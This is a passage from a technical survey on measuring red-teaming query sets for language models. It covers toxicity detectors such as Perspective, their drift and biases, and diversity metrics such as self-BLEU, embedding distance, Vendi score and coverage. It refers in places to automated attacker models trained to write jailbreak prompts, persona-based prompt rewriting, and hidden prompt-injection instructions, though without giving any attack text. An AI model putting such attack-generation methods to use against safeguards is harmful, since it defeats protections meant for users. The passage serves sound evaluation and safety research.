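The formula fails if the error rates don't carry over. If a second set were also 12.5% toxic but more politely worded, the detector might catch only 20% of the toxic queries and flag 4.5% of the set. A tester who corrected this with the old sensitivity would estimate the true share at 3.6% and conclude that the second set was far less toxic than the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that a shared correction is unreliable for comparing models if the judge's accuracy differs between them. Low-toxicity adversarial prompts are chosen partly because detectors miss them, so using error rates from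 another set is especially risky.

A full report of the example would give the 10% and the 12.5%, the range around the second figure, the threshold, and how many queries people read and how they chose them. It would also name the exact model and the dates on which it scored the queries, since researchers learned from Perspective that dates matter.

### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, when publishers and platforms were under growing pressure to deal with online abuse. It was fast and free, supported 18 languages, and gained credibility from its links to Google and Wikimedia. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Once large benchmarks had adopted it, later researchers had another reason to use it, because their results would be comparable with earlier ones. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model from Google, used Perspective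 to measure how the toxicity of the model's text varied with the toxicity of the prompt. As late as January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* used it partly for its "established credibility in academic research".

Hartmann and colleagues sort the 241 papers in their 2026 review by how researchers used Perspective. In 83 papers, researchers tested it as a detector, often against competitors. They used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 papers are critiques of the tool itself.

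The review's main criticism is that Perspective came to define what it was supposed to measure. Some researchers used its score to measure hate speech or the safety of language models without saying that these differ from toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. Developers also used Perspective both to remove text from training data and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, the filter would remove text in that dialect, and the later test would give the model a better grade for avoiding it.

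Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Both descriptions can be right. If half the texts in a set are toxic, a text that scores 0.8 would have an 80% chance of being toxic, but in an otherwise similar set where only 10% are toxic, the chance would be about 31%. The score can therefore be read as a probability only when about half the texts are toxic, which is rarely true of ordinary queries.

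### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't keep an older version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The original scores were from before September 2020. The table shows the distribution of toxicity scores for the full sentences.

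| Perspective score | Original sentences | Rescored sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The texts were identical, but the number of sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale had fallen by about four-fifths. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. A tester who compared a new set of queries with the published figures would have underestimated how toxic the new set was.

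Retraining also changed the ranking of models in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models as they appear. Its maintainers had scored each model's text when they added the model and kept that score. When HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from all 37 models. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same text.

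Mixing old and new scores causes a further error. Many researchers scored their models' continuations with the current version of Perspective but used the published 2020 scores to divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Many of the "toxic" prompts would not have been classed as toxic under the current version, so the models looked less toxic than they did when all the scores came from the same version.

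Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the texts, scores and scoring dates, and to rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the detector has changed and the maintainers need to rescore everything. A company that tracks the toxicity of its test queries from month to month could do the same with a few hundred fixed queries.

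### The end of the service

Researchers won't be able to rescore queries with Perspective after 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and isn't helping users move to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone product of this kind.

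Before the closure, between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. They recorded when each text was scored, because Perspective doesn't reveal its model version. The archive includes *RealToxicityPrompts* and ToxicChat. Researchers can use it to compare a new detector with Perspective on the same texts. It can't recover the scores that older versions gave, and it has no scores for queries that weren't submitted in time. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it only for historical comparison.

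They also propose ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version a fixed name that researchers can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Return scores that reflect how far people agree |
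| Multilinguality | Report accuracy separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open-source, and separate from any vendor and from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and labelling rules to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits, with published results and fixes |
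| Sustainability | Draw on several funders, so that one can leave without ending it |

For measuring query toxicity, the first two of the ten requirements matter most, and Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that meets both. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Guard models let the user supply a definition, but its wording affects the scores, so the definition needs a version number as well. The ten requirements are a proposal, and nobody has built a tool that meets them or estimated what one would cost. The review also acknowledges that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may have the same faults or worse ones.

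### Replacing Perspective with a closed language model

The easiest replacement is a language model that a company hosts, because the tester needs no special hardware and can describe in plain words what should count as toxic. Such models also catch much that older classifiers missed, as GPT-4o did on ToxicChat. OpenAI's dedicated moderation model is free, and according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, it handles Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages better than its predecessor handled English.

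The tester would again depend on one company's decisions. The same announcement says thresholds should keep working much as before when OpenAI releases new models, because the scores are now calibrated. But OpenAI's current guide says the company plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. A tester can reduce the problem by requesting the dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, instead of the "latest" one. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists the dated version as available, but requesting it only helps while OpenAI keeps it running.

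Model changes may already have affected published comparisons. *ShareChat* reports a user toxicity of 2.9%, compared with 6.05% for *WildChat*, and says both figures come from the same OpenAI pipeline. But *WildChat* appeared in May 2024, four months before the date of OpenAI's current model. If *ShareChat* used the newer model, some of the difference may come from the model rather than the users.

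Language models can also have biases that an ordinary accuracy check doesn't reveal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven of them on comments from news sites, using crowd workers' ratings as the standard. On the full set of 1.25 million comments, the workers rated 7.6% as toxic and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments the workers considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

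This bias reversed a finding. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the workers' labels showed it falling by 0.12. The false trend remained even after Haiku's threshold was raised until it flagged as many comments as the workers did. Choosing the model that agreed best with people would not have helped either. On a smaller sample, Haiku agreed with the workers better than Google's open model Gemma did, but only Gemma got the direction of the trend right. Correcting Haiku's results with its overall error rates more than doubled the false rise.

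It is unclear how much of this applies to queries. Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, so this bias may matter little for queries. A different stylistic bias could still distort a comparison between two sets of queries if, for example, one consists of questions and the other of commands. Open models have the problem too, since all seven models over-flagged "you" in the news comments and five of them were open. But a tester can keep a copy of an open model, so anyone can rerun the same measurement years later and look for biases nobody had thought of at the time.

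A fixed version of an open model seems the better main detector, and researchers can report a closed model alongside it if it adds something. Hartmann and colleagues likewise recommend versioned open models for new projects, and human labels where possible. Yue and Vance needed about a thousand human labels to rule out Haiku's false trend in a collection of more than a million comments. Human labelling is more practical here than in studies of online discussion, because a red-teaming set may contain only a thousand or two queries. A small team could read all of them and use the detectors mainly to show what a filter would have caught.

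## Measuring varied wording with self-BLEU

Because near-copies of one query mostly test the same weakness, testers often report a diversity score beside the success rate.

Automated red teaming can unintentionally produce near-copies of the same prompt. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to write adversarial prompts and rewarded it only for success. By the end of three training runs, its success rate against the original version of the target model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but the prompts it wrote for any one harmful request had become more alike. The average distance between them, measured with a model that represents meaning as numbers, had fallen to about 62% of its value before training. In two of the runs, the distance first grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value, so an early check would have suggested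 that training made the prompts more varied. A tester who watched only the success rate would have missed the eventual narrowing. The study had no comparison run with a different reward, so we can't tell from it whether rewarding success caused the narrowing.

Tava measured differences in meaning. Many red-teaming papers use a simpler score, self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the texts in a set share. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation.

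### How BLEU works

Researchers at IBM invented BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2001 to grade machine translations. It compares a candidate text with one or more reference texts, which are human translations when grading translations. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more overlap.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "Best hiking trails" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("best hiking" and "hiking trails") and one 3-gram. The calculation has three steps:

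1. For each length *n*, find the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the references. This share is the precision, *p*ₙ. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, "lake lake lake lake" would have a perfect 1-gram precision against "best hiking trails near the lake". With it, only one of the four words counts, and the precision is 1/4.
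2. Take the geometric mean of the precisions, which means multiplying them together and taking the root. If *m* is the longest length counted, it is the *m*-th root. A single precision of zero makes the whole mean zero.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, *BP*, because a very short candidate could otherwise get a high precision by including only a few safe words.

Together, the steps give

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)¹ᐟᵐ

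If *c* is the length of the candidate in words and *r* is the length of the reference closest to it in length, then

*BP* = 1 if *c* ≥ *r*, and *BP* = exp(1 - *r*/*c*) if *c* < *r*

For translation, *m* is usually 4. This version gives every n-gram length the same weight, but others are possible.

### From BLEU to self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned BLEU into a measure of diversity. They were comparing programs that generate text, and some such programs "collapse" into producing one sentence, or a few very similar ones, over and over. To detect this, they treated each generated sentence as the candidate and all the others as its references, and then averaged the scores. For a set *V* of texts,

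Self-BLEU(*V*) = (1/|*V*|) × Σ BLEU(*t*, *V* - {*t*})

where |*V*| is the number of texts, the sum runs over every text *t* in the set, and *V* - {*t*} is the set without that text. A lower value means more varied wording.

Take three search queries:

- A: "best hiking trails near the lake"
- B: "best hiking trails near the city"
- C: "how do glaciers move rocks"

The table counts n-grams of one and two words, without any of the adjustments described below.

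| Query | Matching words | Matching two-word runs | BLEU against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.816 |
| B | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.816 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

A's score is the square root of 5/6 × 4/5, or 0.816. No brevity penalty applies because A and B are the same length. The set's self-BLEU is the average of the three scores, (0.816 + 0.816 + 0)/3, or 0.544.

If B were instead "top walking paths by the shore", it would share only the word "the" with A. The two would have no two-word run in common, so *p*₂ would be zero and every query in the set would score 0. That is the best possible score for diversity, although A and B still ask for nearly the same thing. A tester could get a low self-BLEU by having a language model reword a single request a thousand times with different vocabulary.

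### The length of the n-grams

A self-BLEU score also depends on choices that papers often don't describe. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports finding no standard implementation and "very significant differences" between the versions in different papers.

Anyone calculating self-BLEU has to choose the longest n-gram to count. Long runs of words recur less often than short ones, so the score usually falls as this limit rises. Zhu and colleagues calculated self-BLEU with four limits for text from several generators trained on image captions. One generator, MLE, is an ordinary language model, and the other three are variants that use a second network as a critic or guide.

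| Generator | Up to 2 words | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| SeqGAN | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.489 |
| TextGAN | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.804 | 0.746 |
| LeakGAN | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.780 |

The same text from MLE scores 0.916 or 0.408, depending on the limit, and the ranking of the generators changes too. TextGAN looks slightly more varied than SeqGAN with a limit of two words, but much less varied with a limit of three. It looks more varied than LeakGAN at every limit except three. These generators are long out of date, but the choice of limit could also change the ranking of two current red-teaming methods.

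With a limit of two words, all four generators score above 0.9, so longer n-grams separate them better. For short search queries, though, a limit of two or three seems more sensible than four or five. A three-word query contains no 4-grams, and two six-word queries can share most of their words without sharing a run of four.

Some papers also change the weights. *TeamLLM* (2026), which measures Chinese text, gives single words a weight of 0.8 and two-word runs a weight of 0.2, and ignores longer runs because they rarely match. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores for runs of one to five words.

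### Smoothing

Plain BLEU is zero if any one of its precisions is zero, so two texts that share many single words but no multi-word sequences score the same as two texts with nothing in common. Smoothing avoids this by replacing zero counts with a small positive number. There are several smoothing methods, and BLEU packages differ in whether they smooth by default.

The choice of smoothing matters most for short texts, which often have no matches at the longer lengths. When A's nearest match is the query about walking paths by the shore, *p*₁ is 1/6 and *p*₂ is 0/5. Without smoothing, A scores 0. If the program replaces the zero count with 0.1, *p*₂ becomes 0.02 and A scores 0.058. If it instead adds one to the top and bottom of the fraction, *p*₂ becomes 1/6 and A scores 0.167.

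### Splitting the text into words

The score depends on how the program identifies words. If someone types A as "Best hiking trails near the lake?" and the program only splits it at the spaces, "Best" no longer matches "best" in B. The number of matching words falls from five to four and the number of matching two-word runs from four to three, so A's score drops from 0.816 to 0.632. Converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation would restore the original score. Without that step, a set of queries from several people will look more varied than it is if some of them use capitals and question marks.

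Other papers use a language model's tokens instead of words. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) computes self-BLEU on the generator's tokens. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) also takes its n-grams from a language model's tokens, because some of its samples contained strings that weren't natural language and had no spaces between them. That is reasonable, but different models divide text into tokens differently. Two tokens may also make up a single long word, so a token-based score with a limit of two isn't comparable with a word-based one.

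### The length of the texts

The brevity penalty can make a short query's score depend on texts unrelated to it. If the candidate is "best hiking trails" and the only reference is "best hiking trails near the lake", every word and every two-word run matches. But the candidate is half as long as the reference, so the penalty is exp(1 - 6/3) and the score is 0.37. Adding "cheap flight deals" to the references raises the score to 1, even though it shares no words with the candidate. It has the same length as the candidate, so the program uses it to set the penalty, which removes the penalty entirely.

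Long texts raise a different problem when they share a template. Suppose every prompt in a set begins with the same 40-word introduction and ends with a 10-word question, and the questions have no words in common. If self-BLEU compares sequences of up to two words, each prompt scores about 0.80, nearly all of it from the introduction. The questions alone score 0. The high score is fair for testing an input filter, because an operator could stop the whole set by blocking the introduction, but it would be misleading as a measure of how many topics the set covers.

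*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares several diversity scores. It found only a low correlation between self-BLEU and length in news summaries, but still advises researchers to report text length beside every diversity score. Researchers can also compare only texts of similar length. Tava did this as an additional check by sorting pairs of prompts into three length bands and comparing the trained and untrained attackers within each band.

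### The number of texts

Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the size of the set, because each text then has more references. An n-gram needs to occur in only one reference to count as a match, so an extra reference can add matches but never remove any. The following table shows the scores for query A against two other queries, first separately and then together.

| References for A | Matching words | Matching two-word runs | BLEU |
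|---|---|---|---|
| "best hiking boots" | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.258 |
| "quiet trails near the lake" | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.632 |
| Both | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.894 |

Together, the two references contain all of A's words and most of its two-word sequences, though neither is very close to A. In a set of several thousand queries, a common phrase will usually occur somewhere, so the score can be high even if no two queries are much alike.

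Adding texts doesn't always raise the score. A new reference can be longer than the candidate but closer to it in length than the other references are, which introduces a brevity penalty. Each new text also adds its own score to the average, and that score will be low if the text resembles nothing else in the set. But when the new texts come from the same source as the old ones, the extra matches usually outweigh these effects.

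Published set sizes vary widely. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* scores sets of five texts, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores sets of ten. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) compares each of 1,000 sentences with the rest, and notes that Zhu and colleagues didn't make clear how many sentences they used. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses 10,000 texts.

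Large sets are also slow to score. Each text must be compared with all the others, so doubling the set roughly quadruples the work. To save time, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) scored only 1,000 of its 5,000 texts, but compared each with all 4,999 others. This makes the average a little less precise but doesn't bias it, because every scored text still has the full set of references.

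Some papers compare texts two at a time, so the score doesn't rise merely because the set grows. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines self-BLEU as the average BLEU over all pairs of texts. In the table above, A's average over the two references would be 0.445 instead of 0.894. Papers call both versions self-BLEU, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes its score as "average pairwise BLEU" while giving the formula that uses all the other texts at once. Pairwise scores can also be too low to be useful. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* treats self-BLEU as pairwise, and none of the human-written or machine-written news texts it tested scored above 0.05.

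### Comparing sets of different sizes

Red-teaming methods rarely find the same number of successful queries. If one finds 200 and another finds 2,000, the larger set will probably have the higher self-BLEU even if the two are equally varied. Perez and colleagues dealt with this by drawing a random subset of fixed size from each set and scoring that. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, made the method more precise. They define

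Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(*V*) = the average of Self-BLEU(*W*) over all subsets *W* of *V* that contain *k* texts

There are usually far too many subsets to score them all, so they draw 100 at random and average the results:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(*V*) ≈ (1/100) × [Self-BLEU(*W*₁) + Self-BLEU(*W*₂) + … + Self-BLEU(*W*₁₀₀)]

A single subset might contain unusually many similar queries by chance, but averaging over 100 subsets greatly reduces this effect. Each text in a subset has exactly *k* - 1 references, however large the original set was.

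With only three queries, A, B and C, we can score every subset of size *k* = 2. The subset of A and B scores 0.816, and the other two score 0. The average is 0.272, half the 0.544 of the whole set, because A appears with B in only one of its two subsets, whereas in the whole set B is always among A's references. Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾ therefore differs from the self-BLEU of the full set, and two values are comparable only if they use the same *k*. With *k* = 2, it is identical to the pairwise version. The tester can't choose a *k* larger than the smallest set in the comparison, so if one method finds very few successful queries, the others must also be measured with a small *k*.

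Small subsets can also hide repetition. Suppose a set of 1,000 queries contains 500 different queries twice each, and the different queries share no words. Each query has an exact copy among its references, so the full self-BLEU is 1. In a random subset of 100, a given query's copy is present only about 10% of the time, so Self-BLEU⁽¹⁰⁰⁾ is about 0.10. If the tester removes exact duplicates first, the score is 0. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) ignores repeated copies by default.

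All three figures are correct, but each would mislead a reader who saw it alone. A reader given only the score of 1 might think the set was a single query repeated a thousand times, and one given only the score of 0 couldn't tell that half the set is redundant. The tester can avoid this by reporting the number of exact duplicates and then scoring the remaining queries.

### Errors in the code

Some differences between published figures come from programming errors. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* reports that the original self-BLEU code includes each text among its own references, possibly by mistake, which leads to very high values. A text matches itself perfectly, so its score would be 1 regardless of the other texts in the set. The formula printed in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* has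 the same fault if read literally, because it compares the whole set with itself.

*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) describes another problem in the original code. When a researcher measured a generator repeatedly during training, the program reused the references from the first measurement. Every later score therefore compared new text with old text instead of measuring how similar the new texts were to one another.

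A tester can catch obvious errors by running the code on sets with known answers. Queries A, B and C should give 0.544 with a limit of two words, equal weights and no smoothing. Code that leaves each text among its own references will give 1 instead. Scoring a different set right afterwards would show whether the program has kept the old references.

### When a higher score means more variety

Self-BLEU falls as wording becomes more varied, so many papers subtract it from 1 to get a score that rises with diversity. *TeamLLM* calls the result "Diversity", and *Intent Factored Generation* plots it so that higher values are better. Others keep the original direction but still call the score diversity. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the "Diversity (D)" column contains self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The following table shows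 how the set of A, B and C would appear under each convention.

| What the paper reports | A, B and C | More varied wording makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.544 | Lower | Zhu and colleagues |
| Self-BLEU × 100 | 54.4 | Lower | *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* |
| 1 - self-BLEU | 0.456 | Higher | *TeamLLM* |

A table by Li and colleagues has two columns labelled "DIV", one for self-BLEU, where lower is better, and one for differences in meaning, where higher is better. One method scores 0.94 in the first column and 0.14 in the second, so its prompts varied little in either wording or meaning. A reader who missed the small arrows in the headings might think the wording varied greatly.

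PersonaTeaming, a red-teaming method, shows how much a "diversity score" can leave out. It has a language model rewrite test prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the diversity score as 1 minus self-BLEU, counting only single words. It takes this definition from *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), the automated method that PersonaTeaming extends.

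A score based on single words ignores their order. "Flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo" contain the same five words, so the pair has a diversity score of 0, even though the trips go in opposite directions. Counting two-word runs as well would give a self-BLEU of 0.5. At the other extreme, A and the query about walking paths by the shore share only "the", so their diversity score would be 0.83.

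The next table gives scores for attacks on one model, from the 2025 paper, and averages over six models, from a later version, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026). In both columns, higher scores mean more varied prompts.

| Method | 2025, one model | 2026, six models |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.61 | 0.592 |
| With a political strategist | 0.49 | 0.553 |
| With a historical revisionist | 0.51 | 0.580 |
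| With a stay-at-home mother | 0.60 | 0.565 |
| With a yoga instructor | 0.54 | 0.633 |
| With generated expert personas | 0.62 | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 0.67 | 0.670 |

In both papers, generating new personas for the prompts gave more varied wording than RainbowPlus alone, while using a single expert persona gave less varied wording. The 2026 paper attributes the lower scores to elements that all the prompts take from the same persona. This is plausible because a persona's occupation and interests would add the same few words to many prompts. Smaller differences are less reliable. The yoga instructor scored below the stay-at-home mother in 2025 but above her in 2026. The historical revisionist and RainbowPlus alone differed by only 0.012 in 2026, while the standard deviation for the single expert personas was more than 0.08.

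The same method and formula can give quite different scores in different papers. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of about 0.84 for RainbowPlus, while the PersonaTeaming papers report about 0.6. Dang's team measured a version that kept only one prompt for each combination of risk category and attack style, and compared it with an older method that produced 100 prompts. In the 2025 PersonaTeaming experiment, each method produced 2,000 prompts. If the score covered all of them, each prompt had far more references, which would raise self-BLEU and lower the diversity score. The two teams also used different language models to write the prompts and started from different examples, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

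Some red-teaming systems also use self-BLEU to steer the attacker. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises the attacking model for prompts whose wording overlaps with earlier successes, using the negative sum of self-BLEU scores for several n-gram lengths. Lee and colleagues also subtract a self-BLEU term when they choose the next query. A low self-BLEU is weaker evidence of variety in these cases, because the attacker can achieve it by making the same request in different words. *TriPlay-RL* reduces this risk by also penalising prompts with similar meanings.

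### What to report with a self-BLEU figure

Readers can't reconstruct these choices from the figure itself, and sometimes a single paper gives more than one, as Ou and colleagues do for their search queries. A tester should state:

- whether the figure is self-BLEU or 1 minus self-BLEU, and on what scale
- the n-gram lengths, their weights and the smoothing method
- how the program split the text, and whether it removed capitals and punctuation
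- whether each text's references were all the others, one other at a time, or a random subset, with the value of *k* and the number of subsets
- which texts were scored (all the queries or only the successful ones), how many there were, and how many were exact duplicates
- the typical length of the texts, and whether they shared a template
- the name and version of the software

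## Measuring varied meaning and coverage of attack types

Because self-BLEU misses paraphrases, testers also compare the queries' meanings or sort the queries by tactic and intended harm.

### Embedding distance

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, the cosine distance between two texts depends on the angle between their arrows. For embeddings *x* and *y*,

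distance(*x*, *y*) = 1 - (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| × |*y*|)

Here *x* · *y* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*x*| is the length of the arrow *x*. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The diversity of a set of texts is the mean distance over all pairs.

A good encoder would place "best hiking trails near the lake" close to "top walking paths by the shore", although they share only the word "the". So mean distance is the natural choice when a tester suspects paraphrasing. But encoders also respond to differences that may not matter to the tester.

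The distance between queries depends partly on their subject, so a hundred queries that apply the same tactic to different subjects will be far apart. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, study hostile instructions hidden in material that AI agents read. Before computing distances, they replace the attacker's goal and any names or addresses with placeholders, so that mainly the tactic remains. Tava instead compares only prompts written for the same harmful request.

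Measured distance also varies with length. Before any training, the prompts from Tava's attacker had a mean distance of about 0.25 among the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 among the longest third. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that trivial edits, such as changing capitalisation or adding an irrelevant opening, can inflate the distances.

The choice of encoder can even change which method ranks higher. In a comparison by Damianakis and Psounis, one method led another by 0.47 to 0.45 with the first encoder but trailed it with the second, scoring at most 0.50 against 0.53. A lead of a few hundredths therefore means little unless it also appears with another encoder.

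### The Vendi score

Mean distance doesn't show how many different things a set contains. The table compares three invented sets of 100 queries.

| Set | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated queries, 50 copies of each | 0.505 | 2.0 |
| Two unrelated queries, 90 copies of one and 10 of the other | 0.182 | 1.4 |
| 100 different queries, every pair 0.505 apart | 0.505 | 19.9 |

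The first and last sets have the same mean distance, but the first contains only two queries. The Vendi score separates them. To calculate it for *k* texts, one builds a table *K* of the similarities between every pair, where similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance. One then finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ of *K*/*k*, which are numbers that standard software can compute and that add up to 1. The score is

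Vendi = exp(-Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where zero eigenvalues add nothing to the sum. If a set consists of unrelated groups of identical texts, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares. In the first set they are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of 2. In the second they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is closer to 1, because the second query adds little.

Damianakis and Psounis describe the Vendi score as the effective number of distinct texts. It runs from 1, if all the texts are identical, to *k*, if they are all unrelated. It isn't a count of topics, as the 19.9 for a hundred different queries shows. The score also tends to rise with the number of texts, so scores are comparable only for sets of the same size, measured with the same encoder. Anything that distorts the distances between texts also distorts the score. It is most useful when a tester suspects that a set consists of a few tight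 clusters.

### Compression ratio

File compression programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy. A repetitive set of texts therefore shrinks more than a varied one. To use this as a measure, one joins all the texts into a single file and compresses it:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio means more repetition. The formula and tables in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* follow this convention, but its prose describes the ratio the other way round, so readers of other papers should check which version each one uses.

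A compression ratio is much faster to compute than self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores. For about 50,000 instructions, the same paper estimated that the pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours. A compression ratio takes seconds, which makes it the obvious choice for very large sets.

Like self-BLEU, gzip compression overstates diversity when queries paraphrase each other. The order of the queries can also matter, because gzip matches text only against the previous 32 kilobytes. In a file of several thousand queries, two identical ones may be too far apart to be matched.

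A variant replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing, which detects repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ. For example, the queries about hiking trails and walking paths have almost the same pattern: both start with an adjective and end with "the" and a noun. In the paper's tests on news summaries, this variant showed more differences between human and machine writing than any other score.

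### Which scores move together

That paper calculates these and other scores for news summaries written by six language models from 500 sampled inputs, and for three kinds of human-written news text. The aim was to find out which scores add information and which repeat one another.

The compression ratio correlated moderately or strongly with most other scores based on repeated words, including those that divide the number of different words or phrases by the total. A tester who reports the compression ratio can probably leave those out. Self-repetition, which counts how often runs of four words recur in other texts, correlated only moderately with the rest. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the compression ratios and self-repetition, so the researchers recommend reporting it alongside them.

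On both news collections, only Mistral and StableBeluga had a self-BLEU above 0.003, while their compression ratios were unremarkable. Self-BLEU had picked up some repetition that compression missed, but this evidence comes from only two models and may not carry over to short queries. A score based on BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings of their words, was less useful. It ranged only from about 0.67 to 0.70 on one collection and didn't separate human writing from machine writing. The researchers didn't compare any of the scores with people's judgments of diversity.

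The researchers found that text length can outweigh all other factors. The table gives compression ratios for the three kinds of human-written text, first at full length and then with every text cut to the length of the shortest one.

| Text | Average length in words | Ratio, full text | Ratio, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 |
| Their first three sentences | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 |
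| Human-written summaries | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 |

The articles look much more repetitive than the summaries mostly because they are longer, which gives them more opportunities to repeat common words and phrases. Cutting the texts to equal length removes most of the gap and also changes the ranking of the models. StableLM's summaries had a higher ratio than Llama 2's at full length (2.724 against 2.543), but a much lower one after the cut (2.393 against 2.960).

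Cutting texts hides any repetition near the end, which may be why the self-BLEU scores of Mistral and StableBeluga fell to 0. Adding a set with shorter texts also means cutting and scoring all the other sets again.

### Coverage and entropy

None of the measures so far shows whether a set tests the harms that the owner of an assistant cares about. For that, someone has to draw up a list of categories and label the queries. The categories may be harms, such as fraud or self-harm, or tactics, such as role play. The simplest measure is

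coverage = categories with at least one successful query / all categories

Damianakis and Psounis use this rule for tactics. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use a much stricter one. They allow 10,000 generated prompts for each combination of harm category and language, and count a combination as covered only if more than 1,000 of those prompts succeed and differ enough in wording from the other successes. A method with 900 such successes in every combination would have 0% coverage under their rule and 100% under the simple one. Because a thousand successes could still concern one topic, Hu and colleagues also group them by embedding and count the distinct topics.

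Coverage ignores how evenly the successes are spread. Entropy measures this. If *pᵢ* is the share of successes in category *i*, and there are *n* categories, then

normalised entropy = -(Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*) / ln *n*

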